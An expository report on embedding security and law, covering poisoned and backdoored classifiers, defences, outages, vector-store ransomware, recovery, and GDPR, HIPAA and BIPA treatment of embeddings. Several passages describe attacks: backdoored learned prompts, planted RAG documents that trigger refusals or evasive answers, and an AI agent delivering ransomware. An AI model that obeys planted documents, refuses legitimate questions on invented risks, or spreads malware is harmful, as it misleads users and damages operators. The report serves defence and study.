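Before deleting the corrupted model, the hospital should run it and its replacement on past cases and compare the results. Suppose the corrupted model has classified 10,000 scans with the boundary at 2.5, and 5% of the patients had pneumonia. The two models classify scans between 2 and 2.5 differently. There are about 180 of these, few enough for a doctor to review in a reasonable time, and 22 of them show pneumonia that the corrupted model missed.

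Repair takes more work in joint training because the classifier expects embeddings from every partner. An insurer that excludes a dishonest partner usually has to rebuild the whole system, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

A model can also have a backdoor that does not involve the stored embeddings, so finding them clean does not rule one out. *BAPLe++* (2026) describes attackers who hide a backdoor in a learned prompt, a small trained add-on that adapts a fixed medical model to a task, and then offer the prompt for download.

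### Robust training and its limits

Robust training is meant to limit the harm from bad records, even if nobody finds them. If the pneumonia classifier used the median of each class instead of the mean, the same tampering would move its boundary only to about 2.07, and the classifier would miss 2.7% of cases instead of 6.7%. The median protects well only while most of a class's records are genuine.

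SecureSplit applies a similar idea to joint training. In each round it transforms the embeddings to make small differences more visible, finds their median and discards those far from it. In Dou and colleagues' test, this reduced VILLAIN's success rate from 76% to 6% without lowering accuracy on normal inputs. Trimmed averaging, which drops the most extreme values, reduced it only to 57%. SecureSplit also assumes that most embeddings are clean, and Dou and colleagues did not test it against swaps like Tasneem's.

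Another approach is to leave out records that make the model less accurate. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) lists this approach alongside outlier tests and the use of small trusted datasets. The approach is poorly suited to feature collision, which barely affects accuracy. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes further methods that examine or correct a finished model. These methods require access to the model's weights and a small set of clean data, and a hospital that rents its classifier may have neither.

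A defence can also do more damage than the attack. Zhao and colleagues tested VFLIP, which tries to identify and repair poisoned embeddings. On the movement data, it reduced the attacks' average success rate from 20% to 6%, but the classifier's accuracy on normal inputs fell from 63% to 0.3%. Dou and colleagues had found the same defence fairly effective on photographs. None of the eight defences that Zhao and colleagues tested, which did not include SecureSplit, consistently stopped the attacks, preserved accuracy and restored the right answers for inputs carrying a trigger.

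### Evidence from real incidents

All these results come from researchers who attacked their own models, so they don't show how often criminals do the same to working systems. The intruders at Qdrant had roughly the access such an attack needs, but that is not evidence that they altered any vectors. Incident reports probably omit such attacks, because an organisation that restores its store but never compares its models may notice only that a classifier has become slightly worse or, as in the pneumonia example, appears to have improved.

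## When embeddings cannot be reached

An organisation can lose access to its embeddings even if nobody copies or alters them. Document assistants and face-recognition doors that depend on them then stop working or give worse results. The loss is usually temporary, because anyone who still has the source texts or photographs can recompute the embeddings. But that can take days, and some of these failures are hard to notice.

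### What cuts off access

| Cause | What the operator still has | What restores service |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody deletes the records | source data, perhaps a backup | restoring the backup or re-embedding |
| Ransomware encrypts the files | source data and backups, if it did not reach them | the same, on a clean machine |
| The host has an outage or does emergency maintenance | everything, but out of reach | waiting, or a copy at another host |
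| The operator loses the encryption key | files that nobody can read | a spare key, or re-embedding |
| Too many searches overload the index | everything, but searches are slow or fail | more machines or fewer queries |
| A supplier withdraws the encoder | intact vectors | re-embedding with another encoder |

A host may also cut off access to protect its customers, as Qdrant did when it took down whole clusters for security maintenance.

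An operator who loses the only key to an encrypted disk can no longer read the embeddings stored on it. This can do more damage than a deletion, because any backups encrypted with the same key become unreadable too. The operator should therefore keep a spare key somewhere else.

When an index is overloaded, some search systems return whatever they have found by the time limit instead of an error, so users get an incomplete list that looks like a normal one.

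### Wiped and ransomed databases

No public report appears to name an organisation that lost a dedicated vector store to wiping or ransom. The closest case comes from the security company Sysdig, whose report *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes ransomware that targets about 180 file types, including the index files of the search library FAISS. In July 2026 an AI agent delivered the ransomware to a machine it had entered through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications.

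Clark names no victim and does not say how many files the ransomware encrypted. He also mentions text that somebody had planted for the agent to find on an earlier visit, so the machine may have been a decoy. The case still shows that at least one criminal has put embeddings on a target list. The ransomware could not send files to its operator, so a victim with a good backup would lose time, but the files would stay confidential.

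Attackers have wiped other kinds of open database for years. *Open databases a juicy extortion target* (2017) cites an estimate by the security company Rapid7 that attackers had ransomed half of 56,000 vulnerable MongoDB servers and 58% of 18,000 vulnerable Elasticsearch servers. Researchers at the GDI Foundation found that the attackers had wiped the servers and left a ransom note, so victims who paid did not get their data back. Trend Micro's *Cyberextortionists Wipe Over 12,000 MongoDB Databases* describes a later wave that emptied 12,564 databases. In July 2020 the automated "Meow" attack destroyed thousands more, mostly Elasticsearch and MongoDB, without demanding a ransom.

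Crimson Vector's *It Started With a Ransom Note* reports that on 26 March 2026 a bot deleted 31.4 million records from an Elasticsearch server that had no password. The machine had a firewall, but Docker, the software that ran the server, had bypassed the firewall's rules. The bot left a note in which it demanded 0.0061 bitcoin within 48 hours.

Wiz, another security company, lists Elasticsearch, MongoDB and PostgreSQL among the databases that such campaigns have hit. All three can also store embeddings, so attackers have probably already wiped some in incidents that the victims recorded as ordinary database losses. The open Chroma databases that UpGuard found would be just as easy to empty.

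### When a supplier withdraws the encoder

When a supplier withdraws an encoder, the stored vectors are undamaged, and software can still compare them with each other, for example to find duplicate notes. But the operator can no longer turn a new question into a vector comparable with them. The operator has to find the same encoder elsewhere or re-embed all the data with a different one.

Changing the encoder for questions without re-encoding the stored texts is worse than an outage, because the search may keep running and return passages in a meaningless order. Vercel's *text-embedding-ada-002*, a guide to one of OpenAI's older encoders, warns that that encoder's vectors are incompatible with those of the text-embedding-3 family. But ada-002 and text-embedding-3-small both produce 1,536 numbers per text, so a store that checks only how many numbers a vector contains accepts vectors from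 both.

*Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API* announced that Google would withdraw the encoder embedding-001 on 14 August 2025 and text-embedding-004 on 14 January 2026. The forum thread *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API* shows that some developers found out from an error message. Google Cloud, the company's service for businesses, gives a later retirement date for text-embedding-004, 1 April 2027. A customer who lost access in January 2026 could therefore have tried Google Cloud, after checking on a few stored passages that it produced the same vectors.

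OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster action. In April 2026 it mistakenly told customers that it would withdraw text-embedding-3-small, then corrected the error. A developer pointed out in *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, that switching models would mean re-embedding "the entire history". OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns in November 2026 included no embedding model.

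An organisation that runs a freely available encoder on its own machines avoids this risk if it keeps copies of the model and the software that runs it.

The least-squares method that ALGEN uses to attack embeddings could also help an operator that has lost access to its encoder. The operator would embed a few thousand stored passages with a new encoder, pair each new vector with the old one for the same passage, and calculate a conversion from new to old. The assistant could then convert each question's vector and search the existing store. The conversion would be approximate, and retrieval margins are often only a few degrees, so this is at best a temporary solution.

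Classifier heads also stop working, because their weights were trained on the old encoder's embeddings. A hospital that changes the encoder for its chest scans has to re-embed the labelled scans and train a new head before it can classify new scans.

### At the hospital and at the door

Suppose the hospital's rented encoder fails, and a doctor asks whether Mrs Larsen can have penicillin. The application sends the question to the encoder and gets an error. A well-built application displays a message that it cannot search and offers to open her record. If the application instead treats the error as an empty result and passes the question to the language model without any passages, the model may output that it found no allergies on record, although nothing searched the record.

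The outage can still cause harm after it ends. Notes that staff write during the night have no vectors until the software processes the backlog. If a nurse records a new drug reaction at 3 a.m., the assistant may appear to be working at 8 a.m. but still be unable to find that note.

Losing part of a store can be harder to notice than losing all of it. Large stores spread their records over several machines, and if one machine fails, some stores return the best results from the rest. The doctor then gets a fluent answer based only on those of Mrs Larsen's paragraphs that can still be reached.

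If the camera at a hospital's staff entrance cannot reach the stored face templates, it cannot recognise anyone, and staff will report the fault within minutes. Engineers have to decide in advance whether the door then stays locked or opens. The door to a pharmacy store should stay locked from the outside, with a badge or key as a backup, but people inside must always be able to leave. A door that keeps its own copy of the templates continues to work when the network fails, but it may admit someone whose access the hospital has revoked since the copy was last updated.

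If the whole gallery is deleted, the system at a staff entrance rejects everyone, and they complain. A system that looks for wanted people raises no alarms, just as on a quiet day, so its operator may not notice the deletion for weeks.

If the hospital loses its face encoder, it can re-embed the enrolment photographs with a different one. If it no longer has the photographs, it has to enrol its 3,000 employees again, which takes 100 hours of camera time at two minutes each. Either way, it has to choose a new match threshold, because a different encoder gives different scores.

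### Stopping, keyword search or answering anyway

An assistant that cannot search its embeddings can stop, search for keywords instead, or let the language model answer from its general knowledge.

| Response | What the doctor gets | Main danger | Will the doctor notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | an error message | delay | yes |
| Keyword search | passages that contain words from the question | missing passages with different wording | only if the screen says so |
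| Answer without passages | general advice about penicillin | mistaking it for advice about Mrs Larsen | often not |

Keyword search works without vectors or an encoder, and it finds exact names and numbers well. But a search for "penicillin" misses Mrs Larsen's allergy paragraph, which mentions only amoxicillin. A list of drug families would fix this example, but not every difference in wording. Keyword search also fails if the hospital kept the text only in the vector store it can no longer access.

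Without retrieved passages, the language model can still state that amoxicillin is a penicillin, but it has no information about Mrs Larsen. Answering general questions this way is acceptable if the application states that it consulted no records. For questions about a patient, the hospital should block such answers and offer clearly labelled keyword search that shows the original passages. A shop can be less strict when its product search fails, because a poor result loses it a sale at most.

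The operator should monitor for failures rather than rely on users to report them. A simple check is to ask the system a test question every minute and raise an alarm if it does not return the expected passage. This would detect an empty index or the wrong encoder, but not the loss of one patient's paragraph.

### Planted documents that block an answer

An attacker can make an assistant refuse a particular question while the store and the encoder work normally. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) did this by adding a single document to the collection. The document opens with the question, so the search retrieves it, and continues with 50 tokens that look like gibberish. A program finds these tokens by swapping one at a time, putting the question to the system, and keeping the version whose response most resembles a refusal such as "I don't know".

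On six small open models, the document blocked answers to 28% to 73% of the questions that the system had answered before. The search never returned the document for any other question tested, so users asking those questions would notice nothing.

This version of the attack has serious weaknesses. Blocking one question took an average of 160 rounds with up to 32 attempts each, or about 5,000 queries to the victim's system. Documents made for one of the small models blocked at most 13% of questions on larger models such as GPT-4o. Rewording the question cut the success rate to 16% or less. A filter can also recognise the gibberish by its perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The planted documents had an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for ordinary ones.

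Later attacks avoid most of these weaknesses. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses documents in ordinary prose. Each document describes a made-up legal or safety risk connected with the question, such as a court order against disclosing the answer, and the model refuses to answer because of its safety training. The attacker develops the document on other models and doesn't need to query the victim's system.

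The table shows the percentage of questions blocked on GPT-5.2 with one document per question. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models. The filter screens new documents for hidden instructions.

| Question set | Shafran and colleagues' attack | Same, with filter | Li, Wang and colleagues' attack | Same, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 21.5 | 5.0 | 76.3 | 73.1 |
| MS MARCO | 19.5 | 4.6 | 68.5 | 67.8 |
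| HotpotQA | 25.2 | 6.5 | 94.5 | 76.0 |

Users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes planted documents that instead make the model discuss the subject fluently without committing to an answer, usually by citing invented disagreements between sources. On three small open models, 80% to 98% of the answers were vague in this way, and at most 14.5% were open refusals. The main tests used older models and 100 questions from each of three collections, so the rates may differ on current systems.

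Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues expect users to blame such answers on gaps in the collection, although they did not test this on users. They seem likely to be right, since a doctor who reads that the notes are unclear about Mrs Larsen's allergies would probably blame whoever wrote them.

All these attacks require a way to add documents, and each document blocks only one question or a few closely related ones. They are better suited to suppressing a bad review or a news story than to shutting down a hospital. Recovery is also quick once somebody checks which passages the search returned. The operator only has to delete the planted document and clear any refusals from the semantic cache.

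### Restoring the store

An organisation should set two limits before anything fails. Tolerated downtime (the recovery time objective) is the longest it can manage without the system. Tolerated data loss (the recovery point objective) is the longest period of recent changes it can accept losing. A hospital might set four hours of downtime and no lost notes, while a shop might accept a day of downtime and a day of lost changes.

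After a wipe or a ransomware attack, recovery usually has four steps:

1. Restore the latest clean snapshot, which is a copy of the store at one moment.
2. Rebuild the search index if the snapshot does not include it.
3. Re-embed everything that has changed in the source data since the snapshot.
4. Attach the current access labels, and only then let users in.

The first step can be fast. Ten million vectors of 1,536 numbers, at four bytes per number, take up about 61 GB, which a gigabit connection transfers in roughly eight minutes. The snapshot must be stored where the attacker could not reach it, so Clark recommends keeping copies offline or in storage that nobody can alter.

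Rebuilding an index of this size can take hours, because the software has to find each vector's neighbours. In the meantime, the store can compare each question with every vector. That takes about 15 billion multiplications, which a server with enough memory can do in about a second. This is too slow for a busy website but bearable for a few doctors using it at night.

A snapshot contains only what was in the store when somebody made it. If the hospital takes one at 2 a.m. and loses the store at 5 p.m., the snapshot lacks the last 15 hours of notes. But those notes still exist in the patient record system. If they amount to 12,000 passages of 500 tokens each, re-embedding them at a million tokens a minute takes six minutes, and the hospital loses no data. The loss is permanent only if the vector store held the only copy of the text or the attacker also destroyed the source.

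The old snapshot also restores old permissions. A doctor who moved to another ward yesterday can read her former patients' notes again, and deleted notes reappear in searches. Re-embedding from source produces no access labels, because an encoder outputs only vectors. In both cases the hospital has to copy the current labels from the patient record system, remove the deleted notes, and test a few searches with accounts that should not see the results.

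### How long re-embedding takes

Without a usable snapshot, or after the withdrawal of an encoder, the operator has to re-embed the whole collection. For 10 million passages of 500 tokens each:

10,000,000 × 500 = 5 billion tokens

5 billion ÷ 1 million tokens per minute = 5,000 minutes ≈ 3.5 days

The job costs only $100 with OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-small*, at the list price of $0.02 per million tokens, and $650 with the larger *text-embedding-3-large*, at $0.13. The bottleneck is the rate limit, the number of tokens a supplier accepts from one account per minute. At ten million tokens a minute, the job takes 8 hours and 20 minutes, so a higher limit agreed before an emergency could be worth far more than the embeddings cost.

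The hospital can re-embed the notes of its current inpatients first, rather than wait three and a half days for the full job to finish. If 600 inpatients have 200 passages each, their notes come to 60 million tokens, which take an hour to re-embed. The hospital can then turn the assistant back on for those patients, with a notice that older records are not yet searchable. It should also reserve part of the rate limit for doctors' questions, or the re-embedding job may use all of it and cause another outage.

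When the old encoder still works, the operator can avoid downtime by building the new collection beside the old one and switching to it once it is complete.

The difference between restoring embeddings and recomputing them is clearest on small devices. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026), Feretzakis and Papaspyridis report that a Raspberry Pi took 1,725 seconds (almost 29 minutes) to embed 950 passages with the BGE-M3 encoder, but 2.7 seconds to load the finished vectors. At about 1.8 seconds per passage, embedding ten million passages would take the device about 210 days.

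The smaller MiniLM encoder embedded 1,745 shorter pieces of text in 72.9 seconds on the same type of device, but it ranks the right passage first less often. Re-embedding at full speed slowed the language model on the device by 64% to 74%, so the assistant's answers would meanwhile take about three or four times as long.

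## When the law treats an embedding as personal, biometric or health data

An organisation whose embeddings are stolen first has to work out whether the law protects them. Most duties to secure data, report a breach or delete a record on request apply only to data about identifiable people. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, calls the point of removing identities from a dataset "legal rather than technical", because the law regulates data that identifies a person. A hospital may therefore have to write to thousands of people if it loses embeddings of its patients' notes, but a shop that loses only embeddings of product descriptions may not have to notify anyone.

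EU law has one broad test for personal data and stricter rules for biometric and health data. The US has no general federal equivalent, so how the law treats an embedding there depends on the state, the industry and sometimes what a company promised its users.

### The EU test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The vector of Mrs Larsen's allergy paragraph relates to her because the paragraph is about her health. The definition does not require the information to be human-readable.

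Whether she is identifiable is harder to decide. The GDPR's preamble says to consider all the means that the organisation or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify her, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The Court of Justice of the European Union restated in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) that a means does not count if the risk of identification is insignificant in practice, for example because using it is illegal or would take disproportionate time, money and labour.

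If a patient number is stored beside the vector, the hospital can use the number to identify the patient, so the vector is personal data. The vector remains personal data for the hospital even if a random identifier replaces the number, as long as the hospital keeps the list that links identifiers to patients.

Deleting the identifiers too does not make the vectors anonymous. The hospital can embed the notes it already holds again and look for the matching vector. An outsider can try to recover the text by inversion, and that text may contain a name. Training such an attack on a commercial encoder costs a few hundred dollars, which is hardly disproportionate for a large collection of medical notes. Someone with another scan of the same patient can search for the nearest vector. A hospital that calls its store anonymous has to show that none of these methods is reasonably likely to identify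 anyone.

### Data that only one party can link to a person

The Court's 2025 judgment arose from the failure of Banco Popular Español. In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, wrote down and converted the bank's shares and some of its debt. It later invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation, and 2,855 people sent 23,822 comments. The SRB passed 1,104 of these to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a random 33-digit code. Only the SRB could link a code to the person who wrote the comment.

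Some of the commenters complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, agreed. It argued that the comments were personal data for everyone, including Deloitte, because the information needed to identify their authors existed somewhere.

The Court rejected that general rule. The same data can be personal for the SRB, which holds the key, and not for Deloitte, but only if Deloitte can neither undo the protective measures nor identify the authors by other means, such as comparing the comments with other data.

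Two further findings limit how much an organisation can gain from this. If the recipient passes the data on to someone who may be able to identify the authors, the data count as personal for both that transfer and the new recipient's processing. And according to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the SRB could identify them when it collected the data, regardless of whether Deloitte could do so later. The case concerned the regulation for EU institutions, but the Court requires the same interpretation of "personal data" under the GDPR.

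A hospital that rents a vector store resembles the SRB, and the hosting company resembles Deloitte. The vectors are personal data for the hospital. They may not be personal data for a host that receives only vectors and random identifiers and cannot find out who the patients are. A host that also provides the encoder as a service has a weaker case, because it has received the patients' notes as plain text.

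Deloitte could read every comment it received, but that alone did not make the comments personal data for Deloitte. Similarly, successful inversion makes a vector personal data for whoever inverts it only if the recovered text identifies someone, alone or with other data the inverter can get. "Rash and facial swelling after amoxicillin, 2019" probably identifies nobody, but it would if the same sentence named Mrs Larsen.

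The judgment does not deal with theft. A legal ban on re-identification is a reason to trust Deloitte, but it gives little assurance about a thief, who has already broken the law. The Court ruled only on the duty to inform people, so it is also unclear how far its reasoning extends to other duties. It probably applies to the hospital's duties after a breach, because the organisation that collected the data also owes those. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* describes a meeting where 115 participants discussed the consequences of the judgment and asked for clarification on several points.

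### The failed attempt to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to LexBlog's *EDPB guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), information would not have been personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. Under the proposal, information also would not have become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify someone. This second rule went further than the Court and would have helped hosting companies and data brokers in particular.

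The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, objected to the change in a joint opinion on 10 February 2026. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. According to a note from the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, a majority of delegations also wanted the new definition removed. The Council's draft also dropped an article that would have let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal. It replaced that article with a new one on pseudonymisation, the practice of swapping identifying details for codes and keeping the key separately.

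The Council's final position, agreed on 21 October 2026 and announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the current definition of personal data. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that new wording would clarify pseudonymisation and when a person is identifiable. Negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own position, so in December 2026 the current definition still applies, and organisations have to interpret it in the light of the SRB judgment. The Commission's version could in theory return in the negotiations, but member states have opposed it since February.

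### Guidance on anonymous data and anonymous models

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) would give organisations a more detailed test, but may still change following a consultation that ran from 8 July to 30 October 2026. The draft offers two approaches. The contextual approach examines what each relevant organisation could actually do with the data. The simplified approach ignores differences between organisations, so it is easier to apply but may classify some data as personal that legally are not.

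Both use three criteria, which McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* explains in plain terms:

- no unique combination of attributes singles out one individual
- nobody can link the data to another dataset about the same person
- nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about the person

Embeddings of patient data do badly on these criteria. Nearly every vector in a store is unique, although it is debatable whether a list of unreadable numbers is a "combination of attributes". The brain scan experiments showed that linkage and inference are possible. A hospital that fails the simplified test can still use the contextual one to argue that a particular recipient has neither a second scan nor an encoder. That argument may weaken over time because, according to LexBlog, the EDPB expects AI to reduce the time and cost of re-identification.

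The earlier Opinion 28/2024 covers AI models, so it matters if a thief copies an encoder or a classifier head. The Irish data protection authority had asked when a model counts as anonymous. The EDPB (2024) answered that regulators should decide case by case, and that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" (quoted in Varytimidou, *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*). According to GRIP's *EDPB opinion on AI models and use of personal data*, for a model to be anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could either identify the people whose data went into it or extract their data by querying it.

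The opinion concerns models, so it does not decide the status of a stored embedding, which is a record about one input. But a hospital cannot assume that a classifier head is anonymous just because it contains only weights. If a membership test reliably reveals that Mrs Larsen's X-ray was in the training data, the first condition is in doubt.

### Face templates and health data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing several sensitive kinds of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. It covers biometric data when an organisation processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person. The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification.

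Ms Berg's template at the staff entrance meets this definition because an encoder produced it from her face and the entrance system uses it to recognise her, whereas an ordinary photograph of her on a company website does not. The definition covers both verification, where the system checks whether she is the person on her badge, and a search through a whole gallery. The Council's position would add an exception for biometric verification, with extra safeguards, but this is not yet law.

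How the law classifies an embedding depends on the organisation's purpose as well as the vector's technical properties. A photo app might compute embeddings to sort pictures into beaches, dogs and birthday parties. These may be personal data, but the app does not use them to identify anyone, so Article 9's rule on biometric data probably does not apply. A thief might still be able to use them to match people, as the brain scan experiments suggest.

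Health data have no such purpose requirement and include any personal data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health. In *Lindenapotheke*, a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, the Court of Justice held that customers' orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data even though the medicines needed no prescription and the customer might have been buying for someone else. Customer vectors that a pharmacy computes from similar orders could well be health data too if they remain linked to an account and anyone can infer an illness from them.

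### Face signatures and face embeddings in the US

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) is the best-known biometric privacy law in the US. It generally requires a company to get consent before collecting a biometric identifier, such as a fingerprint or a scan of face geometry. It also covers information based on such an identifier if the company uses that information to identify someone.

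Clayton Zellmer had no Facebook account, but his friends uploaded photographs of him. Facebook turned the faces in new photographs into strings of numbers called "face signatures" and compared these with stored templates of certain users to suggest whom to tag. Zellmer sued because Facebook had never asked for his consent.

In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, ruled for Meta, Facebook's owner. It rejected the lower court's reasoning that BIPA could not sensibly protect people who had no relationship with the company, but held that the face signatures fell outside BIPA because they could not identify Zellmer. The court read both "biometric identifier" and "biometric information" as covering only data that can identify someone.

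The court relied on evidence from Meta's witnesses that Zellmer had not rebutted. They described the signatures as abstract numbers that revealed no facial measurements, could not be reverse-engineered and existed for a fraction of a second. Zellmer replied that the signatures could reveal a person's age and sex, but the court answered that knowing someone's age and sex is not the same as identifying them.

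The ruling is narrower than it may look, because Zellmer's signatures were short-lived and Facebook had no template of his face to match them with. The court did not decide that a stored gallery of templates falls outside BIPA, and Facebook had earlier paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over templates of its users. Illinois courts are free to disagree with the ruling, since a federal court's reading of state law does not bind them.

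The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took a broader view in its 2021 order against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. According to the FTC, Everalbum had told users it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned it on, but the feature was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off. The order defines a "face embedding" as data, such as a numeric vector, that comes wholly or partly from an image of a person's face. It required Everalbum to delete the face embeddings of users who had not expressly consented, along with the models it had developed with their data.

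Under that definition, Zellmer's face signature would be a face embedding, whether or not anyone could identify him from it. The two decisions do not conflict in law, because the Ninth Circuit interpreted a statute that applies to many companies, while the FTC's order is a remedy that binds only one company, which the FTC alleged had deceived its users. A 2023 FTC policy statement gave face embeddings as an example of biometric information, but it does not bind the courts either.

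### Medical records and breach laws in the US

HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, applies to most hospitals, doctors and health insurers, and to companies that handle patient data for them. It no longer protects patient data that a hospital has de-identified by one of two methods.

The first method, safe harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier and to know of no way to identify a patient from what is left. The list includes names, patient numbers, most dates more exact than a year, full-face photographs, biometric identifiers such as voice prints, and, as a final catch-all, any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The second, expert determination, requires a statistical expert to conclude that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient is very small, even if the recipient also uses other reasonably available information.

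HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers does not mention embeddings, so what went into the encoder matters. If a hospital removes all 18 from a note before embedding it, the encoder never receives the patient's name and the vector cannot retain it. If the hospital embeds the full note and removes the name only from the stored text, the vector may still contain the name. The argument for safe harbor is weak in the second case, especially for anyone who has read the research on inversion and so may know of a way to identify patients.

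A unique vector might also count as a unique code, which would rule out safe harbor for almost every embedding. That reading seems extreme, because the wording of a long de-identified note is unique too. Expert determination is better suited to embeddings, since the expert can test inversion and linkage directly. But it covers the risk from anticipated recipients, such as a university that has signed a contract, and few hospitals would include someone who steals the data.

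Illinois's breach law, the Personal Information Protection Act, covers a person's name in combination with listed kinds of data. The list includes unique biometric data that an organisation generates from measurements of the body and uses to authenticate someone, or a "digital representation" of such data. A face template used at a staff entrance fits this description well. The law does not apply if both the name and the template were encrypted and the thief did not get the key.

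### Unreadable numbers or encoded copies

Meta's argument in *Zellmer* is the clearest version of the view that vectors are harmless numbers. Nobody can look at 768 numbers and see Mrs Larsen's allergy or Ms Berg's face. An encoder also discards information, so the vector is not simply the source in another format. If every derived number counted as personal data, the GDPR would become what critics call a "law of everything", a complaint that appears in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026).

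The opposite view is that an embedding is an encoded copy. Its supporters can point out that a compressed photograph is also unreadable by eye but still shows a person. The EDPB made a related argument in the SRB case, that if data stopped being personal when they reached someone without the key, an organisation could take them outside the law simply by sending them away, even if the recipient's use of them put people at significant risk.

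On the third view, which the Court of Justice adopted for pseudonymised data, whether an embedding is personal data depends on who holds it and what else they have. This view is the most accurate of the three, because the same vector can identify a patient to one holder but not to another. It is also the hardest to apply after a theft, because the victim rarely knows who the thief is or which encoders and patient lists the thief has.

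Research on inversion and linkage can test some of the factual claims on which these views rest.

| Claim | What experiments show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reconstruct the source | attackers can often recover short texts, and generate faces that recognition systems accept | long passages and medical images |
| It would take disproportionate effort | training an attack is affordable, and some attacks need no training for the particular encoder | a thief who cannot work out the encoder |
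| The result would identify nobody | names often survive in short hospital notes | notes that never contained a name |
| Nobody can link the vector to a known person | scans and faces can be matched in small groups | very large stores without metadata |

The first row is directly relevant to *Zellmer* because the court accepted that nobody could reverse-engineer a face signature. Later studies of other encoders make that claim hard to accept as a general rule, but they neither show that it was false of Meta's system nor undermine the evidence that the signatures disappeared almost immediately. Experiments also cannot establish what an operator uses its vectors for, which matters under both Article 9 and BIPA.

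### Three stores

A shop might keep embeddings of product reviews that customers posted without their names. The Court held in the SRB case that an opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who holds it, so the reviews relate to the people who wrote them. If the shop can trace each review to an order, the vectors are personal data for the shop. If it never kept that link, most of the vectors are probably anonymous. An exception might be a review of a stairlift that mentions the writer's village and her husband's stroke, because those details could identify her. If the reviews are already public, a thief learns little more from their vectors. HIPAA does not apply to an ordinary shop, and the Illinois breach law does not list product reviews.

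A hospital that embeds patient notes without names still holds personal health data under the GDPR, because it has the original records and can match them to the vectors. The company that hosts the vectors may be able to argue that it does not hold personal data, if it meets both of the Court's conditions. It will struggle to meet the second if the notes contain exact admission dates or describe a rare disease. In the US, removing only the names does not satisfy safe harbor, because the list of identifiers to remove also includes dates and patient numbers. A hospital that removed every listed identifier before embedding the notes has a much stronger case that the data is de-identified.

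The legal status is clearest for a company's gallery of staff faces. The templates exist to identify people, so they are biometric data under Article 9. Keeping the employees' names in a separate database does not change this, because the company can connect the two. BIPA very probably covers the gallery as well, since the reasoning in *Zellmer* depended on there being no way to identify anyone. The Illinois breach law, however, requires a name together with the biometric data. If a thief copies templates filed under employee numbers without getting the names, the company has lost biometric data under EU law, but the theft may fall outside the Illinois law.

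## What each kind of compromise obliges an organisation to do

If embeddings are personal data, their theft, alteration or loss can be a breach that the organisation must report under EU law. At the hospital with the document assistant, an intruder could copy or alter the vectors of patients' notes, or the store could be inaccessible for 36 hours. The GDPR sets the same reporting deadline for each. Laws on AI, product liability and essential services add duties for some of these events, many of which fall on the hospital's suppliers.

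### The 72-hour rule

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) divide breaches into breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and one incident can be all three. The loss or alteration of personal data can therefore be a reportable breach even if nobody has read the data.

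What the hospital must do depends on the danger to the people in the data:

1. It must keep a record of every breach, its effects and the repairs.
2. It must notify the data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach, where feasible.
3. If the breach is likely to result in a high risk, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay.

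The relevant risks include physical harm, fraud, discrimination and the exposure of medical secrets. An organisation becomes "aware" when it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. It may investigate briefly before that point, but it can't postpone the three-day deadline by not looking. If it doesn't have all the facts by then, it can send a first notice with what it knows and complete it later (EDPB, 2025).

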